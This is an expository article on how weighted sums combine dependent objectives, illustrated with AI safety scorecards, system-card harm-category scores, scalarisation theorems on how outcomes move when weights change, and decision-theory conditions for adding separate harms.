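# Weighted sums of dependent objectives and combined safety scores

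## What a weighted sum combines, and four ways its parts can depend on each other

A weighted sum combines several measurements into one number by multiplying each measurement by a weight that represents its importance, then adding the products. Engineers use weighted sums to choose between designs, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to train one system toward several goals, and testers use them to combine separate results on hate speech, self-harm or privacy into a single safety grade. The sum becomes hard to interpret when the measurements depend on each other, because a change aimed at one can affect the others, and the total can rise while one of them gets worse.

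A tester scores a hypothetical chatbot on three kinds of harm. Before an update, the chatbot responds safely to 80% of the privacy prompts, 85% of the self-harm prompts and 96% of the hate prompts, an average of 87%. After the update, the figures are 92%, 91% and 90%, an average of 91%. The average has risen by four percentage points, but the failure rate on hate prompts has also risen, from 4% to 10%.

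In published safety results, too, the average can rise while one score falls. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, issues a "system card" of test results with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, gives several successive models' shares of acceptable responses in eight categories. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, self-harm rose from 0.846 to 0.937, five other categories also rose, extremism stayed at 0.943, and hate fell from 1.000 to 0.965. OpenAI printed no average for this table, but an equally weighted one would rise from 0.900 to 0.942. The fall on hate may be noise, since OpenAI reports no significance test for this pair of models. GPT-5.3 Instant's hate score was lower in earlier cards, at 0.868 in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) in March and 0.904 in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May. OpenAI warns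 that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so only scores within one table are comparable.

### Objectives, weights and the sum

An objective is a quantity that someone wants to make as large as possible. A harm category is a kind of bad output that testers count separately, such as hate or self-harm. Its violation rate is the percentage of responses that a human or automated judge finds in breach of the safety standard. Names for this rate vary, and *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, calls the proportion of harmful responses the "harmful rate". A lower violation rate is better, so testers use the percentage of safe responses as the objective. A scorecard is a published set of such scores, often with a total.

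With $x_1$ to $x_n$ for the objectives and $w_1$ to $w_n$ for the weights, the total is

$$S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Weighted-sum scalarisation means replacing the list of objectives with this one quantity and optimising it. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2020) gives the standard definition, in which the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It states the definition for quantities to be minimised, such as costs, but the same method works for scores to be maximised. If each $x_i$ is 1 minus a violation rate $v_i$, and the weights sum to 1, then $S$ equals 1 minus the weighted sum of the violation rates, so the system with the highest $S$ has the lowest weighted violation rate.

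Every average is a weighted sum, even if nobody chose the weights. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) uses the percentage of safe responses across ten domains as its total. Pooling responses this way weights each domain by its share of the test prompts. Leaving a category out gives it a weight of zero, which can be enough to change which model scores higher. In the March card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 Instant as better "on average" than GPT-5.1 Instant but gives no formula. With equal weights on the eight categories in the card's main table, the average falls slightly, from 0.909 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.905 for GPT-5.3 Instant. When the three evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm are included, the average rises from 0.899 to 0.921.

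Some outcomes can be ranked without choosing weights. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative improves one objective without worsening another. In the August table, the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant equals the original GPT-5.5 Instant on hate and beats it in the other seven categories. The original is therefore not Pareto-optimal among the models listed, and any set of positive weights will rank the May update above it. The May update is better than the June update on hate but worse on self-harm, so ranking those two requires deciding how much each category counts.

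OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same vocabulary when it claims a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models. The two objectives are the rate of handling harmful requests safely and helpfulness on legitimate requests. Both can improve while safety in a single harm category declines, because the first objective pools many kinds of request. In separate tests with images, OpenAI reports a decline in safety for Astra in the hate category, though it was not statistically significant.

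### Training weights and reporting weights

The formula has two uses that are easily confused. In training, the weights set how much of one objective the procedure will give up for a gain in another, so changing these training weights can change how the system behaves. A tester uses reporting weights to combine scores after testing, which affects the published number but not the system's responses.

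Reporting weights can change which of two models scores higher, even though the models themselves stay the same. With equal weights, the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant both score 0.942. June leads 0.941 to 0.935 when self-harm is counted twice, and May leads 0.949 to 0.944 when hate is counted twice.

Suppose that a developer had both versions ready and shipped whichever had the higher total. The reporting weights would then help determine which model the public uses, as training weights do, even though no training run had used them. (OpenAI released these two updates one after the other, and nothing in its cards suggests that it chose between them this way.) Reporting weights probably influence models more often through a slower process, in which a team tries a change to its training data, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. After enough rounds, the team has optimised the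 system for the published score, including its weights.

Models and their tests are often developed together, which makes this dependence hard to see from outside. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, and reported results for a model update meant to help people in distress. The emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926. These two gains account for about two thirds of the rise in the equal-weight average of all 13 categories, from 0.746 to 0.878, while the extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI describes working with more than 170 mental health experts, and aiming at the new tests is a good idea if they measure the problem well.

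Optimising a combined score stops being a good idea when something other than safety or quality raises it. Graders of HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, check answers against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. In the May 2026 card, OpenAI acknowledges that long answers can push up such scores "without underlying improvements in usability and safety", and it now subtracts points for length. On the professional version of the test, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without that adjustment, the score misleads readers when it is used to describe finished models, and a developer who optimised it would also get a wordier model.

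### Four kinds of dependence

People who call two harm categories "linked" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

The first is a trade-off in what is achievable, where improving one objective limits or worsens another in the same system. *The Tug of War Within* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) for privacy awareness significantly lowered a language model's awareness of fairness. Such a trade-off depends on the methods available to the developer. The same paper reports gains on both objectives from a different method, which suppresses neurons involved in both kinds of awareness. A gain in one objective must worsen another only when the system is already Pareto-optimal among the versions its developer can build.

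Correlation across systems describes a group of systems in which those that score high in one category tend to score high, or low, in another. Among the 11 models in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), those with higher rates of unsafe responses on hate also tend to have higher rates on self-harm. The correlation is about 0.9 on the easier of the paper's two prompt sets (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, 0 none), but it drops to about 0.6 without two Llama models that have the highest unsafe rates in both categories.

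Interaction in value concerns how bad the harms are, whatever their frequency. The badness of one harm changes with the amount of another. A chatbot that reveals where a woman lives does her one harm, and a chatbot that writes abuse inciting people against her does another; a chatbot that does both may put her in physical danger, which is worse than the two harms taken separately and added. In symbols, let $p$ be the amount of privacy harm and $h$ the amount of hate, and let the total badness be

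$$B = a p + b h + c p h$$

When $c$ is positive, each additional unit of privacy harm adds $a + ch$, so privacy harm matters more when there is more hate. A weighted sum of $p$ and $h$ has no $cph$ term, so changing $a$ and $b$ cannot reproduce this effect.

The last kind of dependence is overlap in measurement, where one response or test item counts toward several categories. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), annotators label every response independently for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, so an answer that is both violent and hateful counts in two categories. Benchmarks can also overlap. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) averages five benchmarks and lists four of them as covering violence. Two metrics can also share responses by design. *MME-Safety* combines a harmful rate and a refusal rate into its overall score, and refusing a dangerous request normally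 improves both.

Overlap between categories can determine what an average appears to show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) scores 13 categories, including hate and harassment separately. From the October version of GPT-5 Instant to GPT-5.1 Instant, the hate and harassment scores each rose by 0.091, while mental health fell from 0.944 to 0.883. The equal-weight average of all 13 rose from 0.910 to 0.922. Combining hate and harassment into one category, scored at their midpoint, halves the gain from 0.012 to 0.006. If both are excluded, the average of the other 11 falls slightly. OpenAI merged the two categories in its May 2026 card, explicitly to remove the overlap.

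### Why the four must stay apart

The easiest mistake is to read a correlation across systems as a statement about what will happen inside one of them. Two categories can trade off within every system and still rise together from system to system. Here are two invented systems, each of which its developer can tune in two ways:

| System and setting | Privacy | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| A, tuned to protect privacy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
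| A, tuned to avoid hate speech | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B, tuned to protect privacy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B, tuned to avoid hate speech | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Within A, a ten-point gain on hate comes with a ten-point loss on privacy, and the same holds within B. But each developer releases only one version, and whichever versions they pick, A scores higher than B in both categories, perhaps because A's developer spent more on safety in general. A reader who saw only the released scores might conclude that work against hate speech also protects privacy, which is false for both systems.

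It is also a mistake to infer a trade-off just because the self-harm score improves and the hate score worsens from one release to the next, as in the August table. The two releases may differ in training data, model design and much else, and the table does not separate the effects of these differences. To establish a trade-off, a developer has to train versions of the same system that differ only in the emphasis on each objective.

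Overlap adds a further complication, because categories that share test items tend to correlate across systems even if the underlying behaviours have little to do with each other. None of these data measure interaction in value. A tester could know every system's violation rates and internal trade-offs and still not know whether a privacy failure is worse when it occurs alongside a hate violation.

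### Weights that sum to 1

Weights can also depend on each other. If they must sum to 1, raising one means lowering at least one other. Suppose the tester of the invented chatbot at the start raises the weight on privacy from a third to a half and keeps the other two weights equal. Those two each drop from a third to a quarter. The chatbot's six-point decline on hate now lowers its total by 1.5 points instead of 2, although neither the chatbot nor anyone's view of hate relative to self-harm has changed.

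This is bookkeeping. The tester could have left self-harm and hate at a weight of 1 each and raised privacy to 2; dividing by the new sum of 4 gives a half, a quarter and a quarter again. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which system has the highest total, so only the ratios between weights carry information about priorities. (In a training run the common factor may also change the size of each update, which is a separate matter.)

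So the instruction "raise the weight on privacy" is incomplete. If the tester takes the extra sixth entirely from hate, the weights become a half for privacy, a third for self-harm and a sixth for hate. Self-harm now counts twice as much as hate, although its own weight hasn't changed and the two used to count the same. Anyone who reports the effect of changing one weight therefore has to state what happened to the others. A developer can remove this kind of dependence by dropping the rule that weights sum to 1. But if protecting privacy makes a particular system worse at avoiding hate speech, it will still do so however the weights are written.

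## Mathematical results: how outcomes move when a weight changes

Some effects of changing a weight follow from arithmetic alone, whatever the system does and whichever harms the testers measure. A system's outcome is the list of scores it achieves, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, and the attainable set is the set of all outcomes the developer could bring about. For a list of weights $w$, let $w \cdot y$ be the weighted sum of the scores, and let $y(w)$ be an attainable outcome that maximizes this sum. The weights can be training weights, or reporting weights that a developer uses to decide which finished version to release.

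We assume for now that the developer always finds the highest sum and that the attainable set stays the same when the weights change. Both assumptions can fail, but under them a few lines of algebra rule out some movements of $y(w)$ and show that others can happen.

### Raising one weight

Let the weights change from $w$ to $w'$. The old outcome was the best one at the old weights, so

$$w \cdot y(w) \ge w \cdot y(w')$$

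and the new outcome is the best one at the new weights, so

$$w' \cdot y(w') \ge w' \cdot y(w)$$

Adding these inequalities and collecting the terms gives

$$(w' - w) \cdot (y(w') - y(w)) \ge 0$$

In words: multiply the change in each weight by the change in its objective, add up the products, and the result is never negative.

If the developer raises only the weight on objective 1, by an amount $d$, every other product is zero, leaving $d \, (y_1(w') - y_1(w)) \ge 0$, so objective 1 either rises or stays the same. For example, a developer who raises only the weight on privacy cannot end up with a lower privacy score.

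The proof works for an attainable set of any shape, and for any choice the developer makes when several outcomes tie. Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, prove the same result for minimizing one cost plus a multiple of another. They note that it appears in a 1998 book on ill-posed problems.

With only two objectives, the same conditions also fix the direction in which the other objective moves. Let the weight on objective 1 rise from $w_1$ to $w_1'$ while $w_2$ stays at some positive value. Write $g$ for the gain in objective 1 and $\ell$ for the loss in objective 2. The move was not worth making at the old weights, so $w_1 g \le w_2 \ell$. It is worth making at the new ones, so $w_1' g \ge w_2 \ell$. Together,

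$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}\, g \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \frac{w_1'}{w_2}\, g$$

Since $g$ is never negative, neither is $\ell$, so objective 2 cannot rise. The bounds also imply that if privacy and hate start with equal weights and the developer doubles the weight on privacy, the hate score falls by at least one point and at most two for each point gained on privacy.

Raimundo and colleagues state the result for two costs with positive weights that sum to 1. When the weight on one cost goes up, that cost stays the same or falls, and the other stays the same or rises. Because the weights sum to 1, raising one lowers the other. This has the same effect as raising one weight alone, since with two objectives there is only one ratio between the weights.

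### Three objectives

With three objectives, the scores on those whose weights stay the same can move in either direction. Suppose a developer scores two versions of a chatbot out of 10 on privacy, hate and self-harm, in that order, with higher scores being safer. Version A scores (2, 6, 2) and version B scores (5, 1, 3).

With a weight of 1 on each category, A totals 10 and B totals 9, so the developer picks A. Doubling the weight on privacy raises A to 12 and B to 14, so the developer picks B instead. The privacy score rises from 2 to 5, as it must when a higher privacy weight changes the choice. The hate score falls from 6 to 1 and the self-harm score rises from 2 to 3, although their weights are unchanged. Self-harm improves only because the version that is better on privacy is also better on self-harm.

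B wins whenever $3w_1 + w_3 > 5w_2$. With the other weights at 1, B starts to win when the privacy weight passes $4/3$, and changing the weight below that point has no effect. A developer who raised it from 1 to 1.3 would see no change in any category, and might wrongly conclude that the hate score does not depend on the privacy weight.

The guarantee for privacy itself also disappears once other weights move at the same time. Here are two more invented versions, with their totals under two sets of weights that each sum to 1:

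| Version | Privacy | Hate | Self-harm | Total at weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Total at weights (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2.2 | 5.85 |

The weight on privacy rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the developer switches from C to D, and the privacy score drops from 5 to 3. This is consistent with the inequality. The product for privacy is $0.05 \times (-2) = -0.1$, but hate contributes $(-0.4) \times (-5) = 2$ and self-harm contributes $0.35 \times 10 = 3.5$, so the sum is 5.4, which is positive. The large shift of weight from hate to self-harm drove the choice. Privacy used to count four times as much as self-harm, and now the two count equally.

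Only the ratios between weights matter, so a developer who wants the weights to sum to 1 can raise one weight and keep the guarantee by shrinking all the others by the same factor. Raising the privacy weight from 0.4 to 0.45 this way gives roughly (0.45, 0.458, 0.092), and the developer still chooses C.

A cost can rise along with its own weight even when the outcome can vary smoothly, rather than being a choice between two versions. Raimundo and colleagues divide a total of 1 into three parts and treat the square of each part as a cost to minimise. When the weights go from (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) to (0.16, 0.34, 0.50), the first cost rises from 0.22 to 0.31, even though its weight also rose. Because the weight on the second cost more than tripled, the best division makes the second part much smaller and gives some of the difference to the first.

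### Small changes when outcomes move smoothly

If the outcome shifts gradually with the weights, the side effects follow stricter rules. Let $V(w) = w \cdot y(w)$ be the best attainable sum at weights $w$. When the weights change to $w'$, the developer could still keep the old outcome, so

$$V(w') \ge w' \cdot y(w)$$

with equality when $w' = w$. The difference between the two sides is therefore never negative and reaches its minimum, zero, at $w' = w$. At a minimum the slope of a smooth function is zero in every direction, which gives

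$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} = y_i(w)$$

The rate at which the best sum grows with a weight is simply the current score on that objective.

With a privacy weight of $\alpha$ and the other weights at 1, the best sum is $2\alpha + 8$ while the developer picks version A and $5\alpha + 4$ once the developer switches to version B. The slope is A's privacy score, 2, before the switch and B's, 5, after it. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.1 lifts the total from 10 to 10.2, even though the chatbot is the same. The switch happens at $\alpha = 4/3$, where the graph has a kink because the slope jumps. Fornasier and colleagues prove that, in general, the derivative of the best sum with respect to a weight exists exactly where all the best outcomes, including those that the developer can only approach, have the same score on that objective.

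Now suppose that $V$ is smooth enough to differentiate twice. The order of differentiation then makes no difference, so

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial w_j \, \partial w_i} = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial w_i}$$

Cross-effects are symmetric. If a small increase in the weight on privacy raises the self-harm score at a certain rate, then a small increase in the weight on self-harm raises the privacy score at the same rate. This result applies when the developer can change one weight at a time, without requiring the weights to sum to 1.

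There is also a budget. Multiplying every weight by the same number $c$ leaves the best outcome unchanged, so $y_i(cw)$ does not vary with $c$. Differentiating it with respect to $c$, at $c = 1$, gives $\sum_j w_j \, \partial y_i / \partial w_j = 0$, and by symmetry

$$\sum_j w_j \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial w_i} = 0$$

When one weight changes slightly, the resulting changes in the objectives, each multiplied by its weight, add to zero. If all the weights are positive, a gain on any objective therefore comes with a loss on at least one other.

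An invented table shows how the rules fit together. Each row gives the effects of raising one weight, in points of score per unit of weight, starting from equal weights of 1:

| Weight raised | Effect on privacy | Effect on hate | Effect on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | +4 | −5 | +1 |
| Hate | −5 | +8 | −3 |
| Self-harm | +1 | −3 | +2 |

Each row of the table sums to zero, the table is symmetric, and raising a category's weight never makes its own outcome worse. In this example, raising the weight on either privacy or self-harm improves the outcomes for both and worsens the outcome for hate. With only two objectives, raising the weight on one could not improve the other, because the whole offsetting loss would fall on that other objective.

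The rules also reduce the number of measurements a developer needs. Measuring the privacy row gives the privacy column by symmetry, and one more number, such as the effect of the hate weight on the hate score, is enough to fill in the rest. In principle, a developer can also use the rules to check a training process. If the measured effects of small changes are asymmetric by more than noise can explain, then the developer is probably not finding the highest sum, or the outcome is not changing smoothly.

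The symmetry fails for large changes. In the choice between A and B, raising the privacy weight from 1 to 2.1 raises the self-harm score by one point, while raising the self-harm weight from 1 to 2.1 raises the privacy score by three. The budget still holds as a pair of inequalities. Switching from A to B changes the total by $3 - 5 + 1 = -1$ at the old weights, which cannot be positive, and by $6 - 5 + 1 = 2$ with the privacy weight doubled, which cannot be negative. So a gain on one objective still requires a loss on another, but which objective loses depends on what the developer can build and cannot be determined from the weights.

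### Compromises that no weights select

A developer who maximises a weighted sum with positive weights always gets a Pareto-optimal outcome. If another attainable outcome were better on one objective and no worse on the rest, its sum would be higher, and the developer would have chosen it. Raimundo and colleagues trace this result to a 1968 paper by A. M. Geoffrion. The weights have to be positive. If the weight on hate is zero, versions that score (10, 0) and (10, 5) on privacy and hate are tied, and the developer may release the worse version, (10, 0).

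The reverse is false, because some Pareto-optimal outcomes do not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose a developer has three versions, with scores on privacy and hate of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The balanced version is Pareto-optimal because each of the others is worse than it on one objective. If the weights sum to 1, its total is always 4. But one of the weights must be at least a half, so the better of the two extremes totals at least 5, and the balanced version never has the highest total.

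In *MONISE*, Raimundo and Von Zuben (2017) prove the general rule that no positive weights select an outcome if some mix of other outcomes is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, an equal mix of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. With any positive weights, the mix's weighted total is the average of the totals for (10, 0) and (0, 10), so at least one of those two outcomes scores as high as the mix or higher, and therefore higher than (4, 4).

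The developer may be unable to build the mix. If the developer could send half of all conversations to each extreme version, the average scores would be (5, 5), and (4, 4) would no longer be Pareto-optimal on average. But each conversation would still go to a chatbot that fails completely on one of the two harms, which someone who wanted a compromise was presumably trying to avoid.

If the middle version scores (6, 6) instead, it is better than the mix, and the developer selects it whenever both weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The result depends on whether the middle outcome lies inside or outside the straight line between its neighbours. A set is convex if every mix of two members also belongs to it. A convex attainable set has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum, though some weights may be zero and other outcomes may tie with it. Raimundo and colleagues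 credit this condition to a 1999 book by Kaisa Miettinen. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, had already given a geometrical argument for the converse, that weighted sums reach all parts of the Pareto-optimal set only when its curve is convex.

How much a developer loses when a weighted sum misses a compromise depends on whether the objectives are costs to minimise or scores to maximise. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues, 2023) reviews results showing that weighted sums can supply decent substitutes when minimising costs, but that the substitutes can be arbitrarily poor when maximising scores.

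This seems odd at first, because maximising the weighted share of safe responses and minimising the weighted violation rate pick the same version. To prove the guarantee for costs, take an unreachable version with violation rates $v_1, \dots, v_n$, all above zero, and give category $i$ the weight $1/v_i$. The weighted total for this version is then $n$. The version with the lowest total therefore has a total of at most $n$, so its violation rate in category $i$ is at most $n v_i$. For example, if a version that fails on 3% of privacy prompts and 3% of hate prompts is unreachable, the weights can select some version that fails on at most 6% of each.

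The bound is reassuring when violation rates are low and there are few categories. It is less reassuring with eight categories, where the factor is eight. For the version that scores (4, 4), which fails 60% of the time, the bound is 120% and therefore useless. The loss has no limit when measured as a ratio of safe responses, since replacing (4, 4) with (10, 0) lowers the hate score from 4 to 0.

There is some evidence that gaps of this kind do little harm when a developer only wants a varied set of candidates. Raimundo and colleagues tested their own weighted-sum method, also called MONISE, on knapsack problems, in which the solver packs whole items under a weight limit to maximise several kinds of value. Because items cannot be split, the attainable set is not convex. MONISE still covered the Pareto-optimal outcomes better than eight competing methods in 7 of 10 cases, and came second in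 the other 3. The researchers attribute the strong performance of weighted sums to the small number of outcomes they requested, five per objective. But a developer who wants one particular compromise may need another way of combining scores, such as choosing the version whose worst score is highest.

Even when some weights would select a compromise, finding them takes some care, because evenly spaced weights can mostly select extremes. Suppose a developer compares the versions (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) using privacy weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The balanced version wins outright only at 0.5 and ties with an extreme at 0.4 and 0.6, while an extreme wins the other eight trials. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who work on robots with competing objectives, point out that evenly spaced weights are often inefficient and give no bound on the error.

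A better method for two objectives is non-inferior set estimation, introduced in 1979. It starts from two known outcomes, finds the weights at which they tie, and optimises again with those weights. For example, the extremes (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie at equal weights, and optimising with those weights finds (6, 6). The monotonicity theorem guarantees that any new outcome lies between the two starting points, so the developer can keep subdividing the gaps. With three objectives the guarantee fails, and the outcomes may not tie at sensible weights. In one of Raimundo and colleagues' examples, three outcomes tie at the weights (−0.14, 1.08, 0.06), and the negative weight would reward the system for making the first cost worse.

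### Ties and jumps

With the versions (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), raising the privacy weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the outcome from one extreme to the other, so both scores change by ten points. At exactly 0.5 the extremes tie, and the weights do not determine which one the developer gets.

Ties like this are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, a paper from June, prove that almost every list of positive weights selects at most one outcome, whether or not the attainable set is convex. "Almost every" has a precise meaning here: someone who drew the weights at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of hitting an exception. Many different systems may share the winning total, but outside the exceptions they all have the same scores on every objective. ("At most one" allows for cases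 in which the developer can get ever closer to the highest sum without reaching it.)

The proof starts from the monotonicity result that an objective never falls as its weight rises and the other weights stay fixed. If two tied outcomes differ on that objective, the objective must jump as the weight passes the tie. A quantity that never falls can jump at only countably many points, meaning points that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This completes the proof for two objectives, because only the ratio of the weights matters. For more objectives, Fornasier and colleagues apply the argument to one weight at a time and show that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights. Klemenc and Scagliotti then divide all the weights by one of them, which changes no outcome, to put the ordinary weighted sum in the form that the earlier theorem covers.

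There can still be many exceptions. Fornasier and colleagues construct a problem in which the favoured objective rises by one unit when its weight passes 1/2, again at 3/4, again at 7/8, and so on without end as the weight approaches 1. With three objectives, the exceptions can form lines. For example, versions A and B tie wherever $3w_1 + w_3 = 5w_2$, a straight line across the triangle of weights that sum to 1.

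A unique outcome can still be unstable. At a privacy weight of 0.499, the developer gets only (0, 10), but changing the weight by 0.002 reverses the result. Klemenc and Scagliotti give an example in which compromises are optimal only at the exceptional weights. If the attainable outcomes form the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), any unequal weights select one end of the line, and at equal weights every point ties. They remark that missing the exceptional weights may matter in practice. It would in this example, because someone who missed the equal weights would see only the two ends.

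### What the theorems assume

If a developer raises only the weight on privacy and the privacy score falls, one of the assumptions did not hold. Either at least one of the runs did not find the highest sum, or the attainable set changed between runs.

It takes only a small shortfall to undo the guarantee. Suppose that each run ends within $\varepsilon$ of the highest sum at its own weights. Repeating the derivation with this slack gives

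$$(w' - w) \cdot (y(w') - y(w)) \ge -2\varepsilon$$

so when the developer raises one weight by $d$, its objective can fall by as much as $2\varepsilon / d$. The smaller the change in the weight, the weaker the guarantee.

For example, suppose version A scores 5 on privacy and 4.95 on hate, while version B scores 1 on privacy and 9.05 on hate. With both weights at 1, A totals 9.95 and B totals 10.05. Raising the privacy weight to 1.05 changes the totals to 10.2 for A and 10.1 for B. A process that stops anywhere within 0.1 of the best total could return A before the change and B after it. The privacy score would then fall by four points after its weight was raised, even though each run came within about 1% of the best total.

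Some results extend to imperfect optimisation, but they are limited. Klemenc and Scagliotti show that, for almost all weights, any sequence of attempts whose totals approach the best possible value also approaches the same set of scores, unless the totals can improve without limit. This gives no bound for a process that stops early. Fornasier and colleagues also consider critical points, where no small adjustment gives an immediate improvement, so a gradual search may stop there. Under further technical conditions, and for all but countably many weights, two critical points with the same total also agree on each of the two terms in the sum. Two runs that stop at critical points with different totals can still have quite different trade-offs, and model training, which searches by small adjustments, is not guaranteed to reach the best possible total.

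Choosing among finished versions is a much safer case. A developer with five candidates can compute all five totals and pick the highest, so the optimisation is exact and the attainable set is the list of candidates. That is why, in the imagined choice between the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, counting self-harm twice had to favour the update with the higher self-harm score. The guarantee covers only the measured scores, so if the measurements are noisy, the version that looks better on self-harm may really be worse.

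A change in the attainable set is harder to notice. Suppose the developer of A and B doubles the weight on privacy and, in the same month, acquires better training data that makes a version scoring (1, 9, 9) possible. It totals 20 at the new weights, against 12 for A and 14 for B, so the developer releases it. The privacy score falls from 2 to 1 after its weight has doubled, while the other two scores rise. The change in weight did not cause the fall, since the new version would have won by a larger margin at the old weights, 19 to 10.

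## Decision theory: when adding up separate harms measures total harm

The inequalities above show which outcome a developer gets by maximising a weighted sum. Whether the sum measures what the developer cares about is a separate question, which would remain even if the developer could build any chatbot. Two chatbots can have the same violation rate in every category and still do different amounts of harm, because two failures in the same conversation can do more or less harm than the same failures in separate conversations.

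Decision theorists worked out most of the conditions for adding separate objectives in the 1960s and 1970s, with problems such as choosing a job or a factory site in mind. Some of these conditions guarantee only that a sum puts outcomes in the right order, which is not enough for a safety score.

### Ranking known outcomes

Suppose a tester knows exactly how many failures each version of a chatbot will produce. Each self-harm failure does 4 units of harm. Each privacy failure does 1 unit when the chatbot produces little hate speech but 3 units when it produces a lot, because people incited against someone can use a leaked address. One version has only three privacy failures, and another has only one self-harm failure. If both produce little hate speech, the first version does less harm (3 units against 4), but if both produce a lot, it does more (9 against 4). So even when the two versions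 produce the same amount of hate speech, the tester can't rank them on privacy and self-harm without knowing what that amount is.

A group of objectives is preferentially independent of the rest when this never happens, so that the ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group stays the same at every fixed level of the other objectives. The economist Gérard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), proved the central theorem. Roughly, if there are at least three objectives, every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, and preferences have no sudden jumps, then some sum

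$$v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n)$$

ranks all outcomes correctly. With only two objectives, the theorem needs a further condition.

A scorecard that takes a weighted sum of violation rates also requires each $v_i$ to be a straight line, so that every additional percentage point in a category does the same harm. But $v_i$ may be curved, for instance if the first few failures in the hate category matter more than later ones.

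The theorem also does not cover the size of the differences between outcomes. Suppose a privacy failure or a hate failure alone does 0.3 units of harm, and both in one conversation do 1.0. Giving one point to each failure produces totals of 0 for neither, 1 for either alone, and 2 for both. These totals rank the outcomes correctly, but they imply that a second failure adds as much harm as the first, when the first adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.7.

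*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) builds a theory on comparing how strongly someone prefers one change in outcome to another, and gives conditions under which a sum measures that strength correctly. *On (measurable) multiattribute value functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) lists papers in the journal *Decision Analysis* that justify adding by citing preferential independence, without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference.

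### The lottery test

Violation rates are frequencies, so a person who starts a chatbot conversation faces a lottery over failures. The natural way to test whether harms can be added is therefore a choice between two lotteries. The first has a 50% chance of both a privacy failure and a hate failure, and a 50% chance of neither. The second has a 50% chance of only a privacy failure and a 50% chance of only a hate failure. Each failure is equally likely in both lotteries, which differ only in whether the failures occur together.

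Someone who is indifferent between all such pairs of lotteries, at every level of the two harms, has preferences with additive independence, as Raiffa and Keeney (1975) call it in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of their book on the subject. Let $U(1,0)$ be the harm of a privacy failure alone, $U(0,1)$ the harm of a hate failure alone, $U(1,1)$ the harm of both, and $U(0,0) = 0$ the harm of neither. If expected harm is what matters, indifference means

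$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}U(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0,1)$$

and therefore $U(1,1) = U(1,0) + U(0,1)$. The harm of both failures is the sum of the separate harms.

In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn (1965) proved the general version for any number of objectives, without assuming that they vary smoothly. He observed that most procedures for rating people and products depend on this kind of independence, often implicitly.

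A weaker condition leaves room for interaction. Privacy harm is utility independent of hate if a person's preferences between gambles on privacy harm stay the same at every fixed level of hate. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived the formulas that follow from assumptions of this kind. When each of two harms is utility independent of the other, total harm has the form

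$$U = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + K k_1 k_2 u_1 u_2$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ measure the two harms from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst level. The constant $k_1$ is the total harm when $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$, $k_2$ is the total harm in the reverse case, and $K$ sets the strength of the interaction, like $c$ in the earlier formula for total badness. Total harm is scaled to equal 1 when both harms are at their worst, so the coefficient of the last term is $K k_1 k_2 = 1 - k_1 - k_2$. In the example where either failure alone gives a total harm of 0.3, this coefficient is 0.4 and $K$ is about 4.4.

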